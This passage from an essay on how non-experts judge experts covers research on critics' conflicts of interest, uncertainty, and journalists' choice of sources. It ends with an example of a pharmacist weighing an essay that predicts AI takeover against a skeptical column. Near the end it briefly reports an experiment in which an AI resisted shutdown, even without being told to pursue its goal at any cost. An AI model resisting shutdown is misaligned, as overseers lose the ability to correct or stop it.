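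Readers respond less consistently to a critic's disclosed interests than to the critic's expertise. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 320 people in all. Each person read 16 short news articles, each describing a scientific finding and quoting a critic who disputed it. The critic sometimes worked in an unrelated field and sometimes had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. In all three experiments, readers trusted the original scientist more if the critic worked in an unrelated field, but only the students in the first experiment took account of the critic's interests.

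In the third experiment, readers did trust a critic with a vested interest less (*d* = 0.40), but they didn't become more confident in the finding the critic disputed. They seem to have noticed the interest without taking it into account when judging the dispute. Americans are suspicious enough in general. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes a 2023 survey in which 70% expected scientists not to publish a finding that went against the interests of the organization running the study.

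Scientists lose little trust by admitting uncertainty if they express it in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number, an effect so small that detecting it took a sample of more than 10,000 people. Trust in the source didn't fall. Saying in words that a forecast was uncertain did make people trust the number less.

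There is less evidence on whether non-specialists can use open data as a test. Bottesini, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2022), in *What do participants think of our research practices?*, surveyed 1,873 people who had just taken part in psychology studies. Between 68% and 81% called questionable practices such as cherry-picking results unacceptable. People who hold these opinions about how scientists should behave may still not notice whether a paper's data were shared. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* suggests that signs of openness may be less intuitive to readers than familiar signs of quality such as a large sample.

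| What readers learned | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 97% of climate scientists agree | 10,527 in 27 countries, about a third of them in each group | Estimate of the consensus: *d* = 0.47. Belief that climate change is real: 0.06. Belief that humans cause it: 0.10. Support for public action: 0.02 |
| A critic works in an unrelated field | 105 students, 110 people online, 105 Australians | Trust in the original scientist: *d* = 0.39, 0.26 and 0.27. Belief in the finding: 0.32, 0.14 and 0.24 |
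| A critic has a vested interest | The same | Students: *d* = 0.15 for trust and 0.21 for belief. No significant effect in the other groups |
| A statistic has a range around it | More than 10,000 | Slightly less trust in the number, no change in trust in the source |

A marker can change how much readers trust sources without helping them tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Suppose readers trust 60% of reliable sources and 40% of unreliable ones, so they judge 60% of each kind correctly. Every source then adds a badge, and readers now trust 70% of reliable sources and 50% of unreliable ones. They judge more of the reliable sources correctly (70%) but fewer of the unreliable ones (50%). If there are equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy is still 60%.

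None of the experiments in the table tested whether readers got better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Većkalov and colleagues measured only how accurately people estimated the size of the consensus, after telling them the answer. Van Antwerpen and colleagues took all 16 findings from papers in *Nature* and *Science*, so readers had no false ones to reject. A direct test would use scientific disputes that evidence has since settled. Researchers would hide the outcomes, teach half of the readers Anderson's tests and count how often each half chose the right side.

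### Checking oneself and being persuaded

Readers can also be biased when they apply a sound test. The psychologist Dan Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for when people process information in ways that protect their standing in a group. In 2020 the philosopher Johnny Brennan suggested that novices should therefore examine how reliably they choose experts. One way is to write down which source you hope will do better, then check whether you judge the same fault equally harshly in both.

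This can expose a double standard but can't supply missing knowledge. Brennan gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan considers him a trespasser but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks the problem is even harder because climate science needs physicists, so Happer's being a physicist doesn't show that he is outside his field.

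If most people can't or won't use the tests, governments might try to persuade them directly, for instance by sending a conservative to talk to other conservatives about climate change. The philosopher Robin McKenna has examined whether such "science marketing" is legitimate, and argues that some ways of winning acceptance for science would be undemocratic, so Anderson's conflict between good policy and democracy is harder to resolve than Anderson supposes. But McKenna doubts that marketing always violates people's autonomy, and thinks that careful use of it may even help them learn to think about science for themselves. Marketing is still a poor guide to truth, because an oil company could use the same methods.

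Levy would rather change the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. As societies grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed ways to guarantee quality and credit. Levy wants something similar for information, so that reliable news outlets reach more people and experts are more visible than charlatans. *A framework for assessing the trustworthiness of scientific research findings* proposes indicators that might help, such as whether an ethics board reviewed the research.

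Somebody would have to decide which outlets and experts are reliable, and Levy admits that governments and companies would be tempted to abuse that power. Giving the job to AI wouldn't avoid the problem. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* points out that programmers can't confirm that a misinformation filter works unless they already know which claims are false, which is what they wanted to use the filter to find out. The paper favors a system in which many human intermediaries, such as journalists, challenge one another.

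### How journalists choose experts

Journalists already make many of these choices for the public, often on grounds other than expertise. According to Time, they also look for experts who are nearby, available at short notice and willing to state a clear opinion, and they favor people other journalists have quoted. Some begin with a conclusion and look for an expert to support it. British newspapers have quoted "experts" who had false credentials or didn't exist.

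Danish newspapers quoted researchers about seven times as often in 2001 as in 1961. Over the same period, the researchers they quoted went from describing their own findings to mostly commenting on politics and current events. So a reader who sees a professor's title may be getting an opinion on something the professor has never studied. But a study of German reporting on COVID-19 found that journalists tended to choose scientists with high expertise in the subject.

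Journalists have an advantage over other novices because they can call several leading experts and ask one to respond to another's objections. Zvi Reich, who studies journalism, told Time that reporters should keep a "shadow board" of advisers for each subject they cover and consult it before deciding whether there is a story. He compares reporters to family doctors, who need to know when to refer a patient to a specialist. But reporters choose their own boards, and one who picks only safety researchers, or only skeptics, will get consistent but one-sided advice.

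The philosopher and journalist Vanessa Schipani suggests questions that need less technical knowledge. Reporters can ask scientists why they reject alternatives, what evidence would change their minds and whether anyone is looking for it. They can also ask about values, such as how a scientist weighs slowing a virus against economic harm. On AI, a reporter could ask the same questions of someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who doesn't, and print both sets of answers. Readers could then see whether either person had avoided a question.

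### One hour with two sources

Suppose Nadia, a pharmacist, has an hour to compare two sources. One is an essay in which a researcher at a nonprofit argues that AI will probably seize control from people by 2045. The other is a newspaper column in which a computer science professor calls this a fantasy. Before she starts, she writes down that she hopes the column is right.

| Minutes | Check | Essay | Column | Result |
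|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Expertise | Doctorate in machine learning, six papers on testing AI models | Over 100 papers on computer vision, none on AI risk | Fails: the ranking depends on which field she chooses |
| 10–20 | Interests | Names its main donor, who funds work on AI risk | Doesn't mention the professor's consulting for an AI company, which a university page lists | Succeeds |
| 20–35 | Use of a survey that both cite | Says half of AI researchers expect extinction, when half gave it at least a 10% chance | Reports the median answer correctly | Succeeds |
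| 35–45 | Replies to critics | Answers an objection to its main experiment | Repeats a claim that a critic has disputed, but the professor may not have seen the criticism | Needs help: she can't judge the essay's reply or find out what the professor knew |
| 45–55 | Data | Links to the experiment's full records | Relies on general arguments and has no data to share | Needs help: she can't interpret the records |
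| 55–60 | Consensus | Experts are divided | Experts are divided | Succeeds, but gives her no reason to prefer either source |

Nadia started by giving each source a 50% chance of being reliable. She guesses that 10% of reliable writers and 30% of unreliable ones would misreport a survey so badly, which lowers the essay's chance to 25%. She also guesses that 20% of reliable writers and 40% of unreliable ones would fail to mention a job like the professor's, which lowers the column's chance to 33%. Slightly different guesses would reverse the order, so she shouldn't conclude that the column is the better source, and she still doesn't know whether AI will seize control.

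She has learned not to repeat the essay's claim about the survey, and not to rely on the column alone when it praises AI companies' safety work. She also knows what to ask other people. The essay's critic objected that the researchers had told the AI to pursue its goal at any cost, and the essay's reply is that the AI also resisted shutdown without that instruction, though less often. A friend who writes hospital software could count those cases in the records without being an expert on AI. A journalist could ask the professor about the consulting and the unanswered criticism.

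Nadia then looks at her notes on the two authors' interests. She spent seven minutes on the essay's donor and only three on the professor's consulting, so she goes back to find out how much the company paid.
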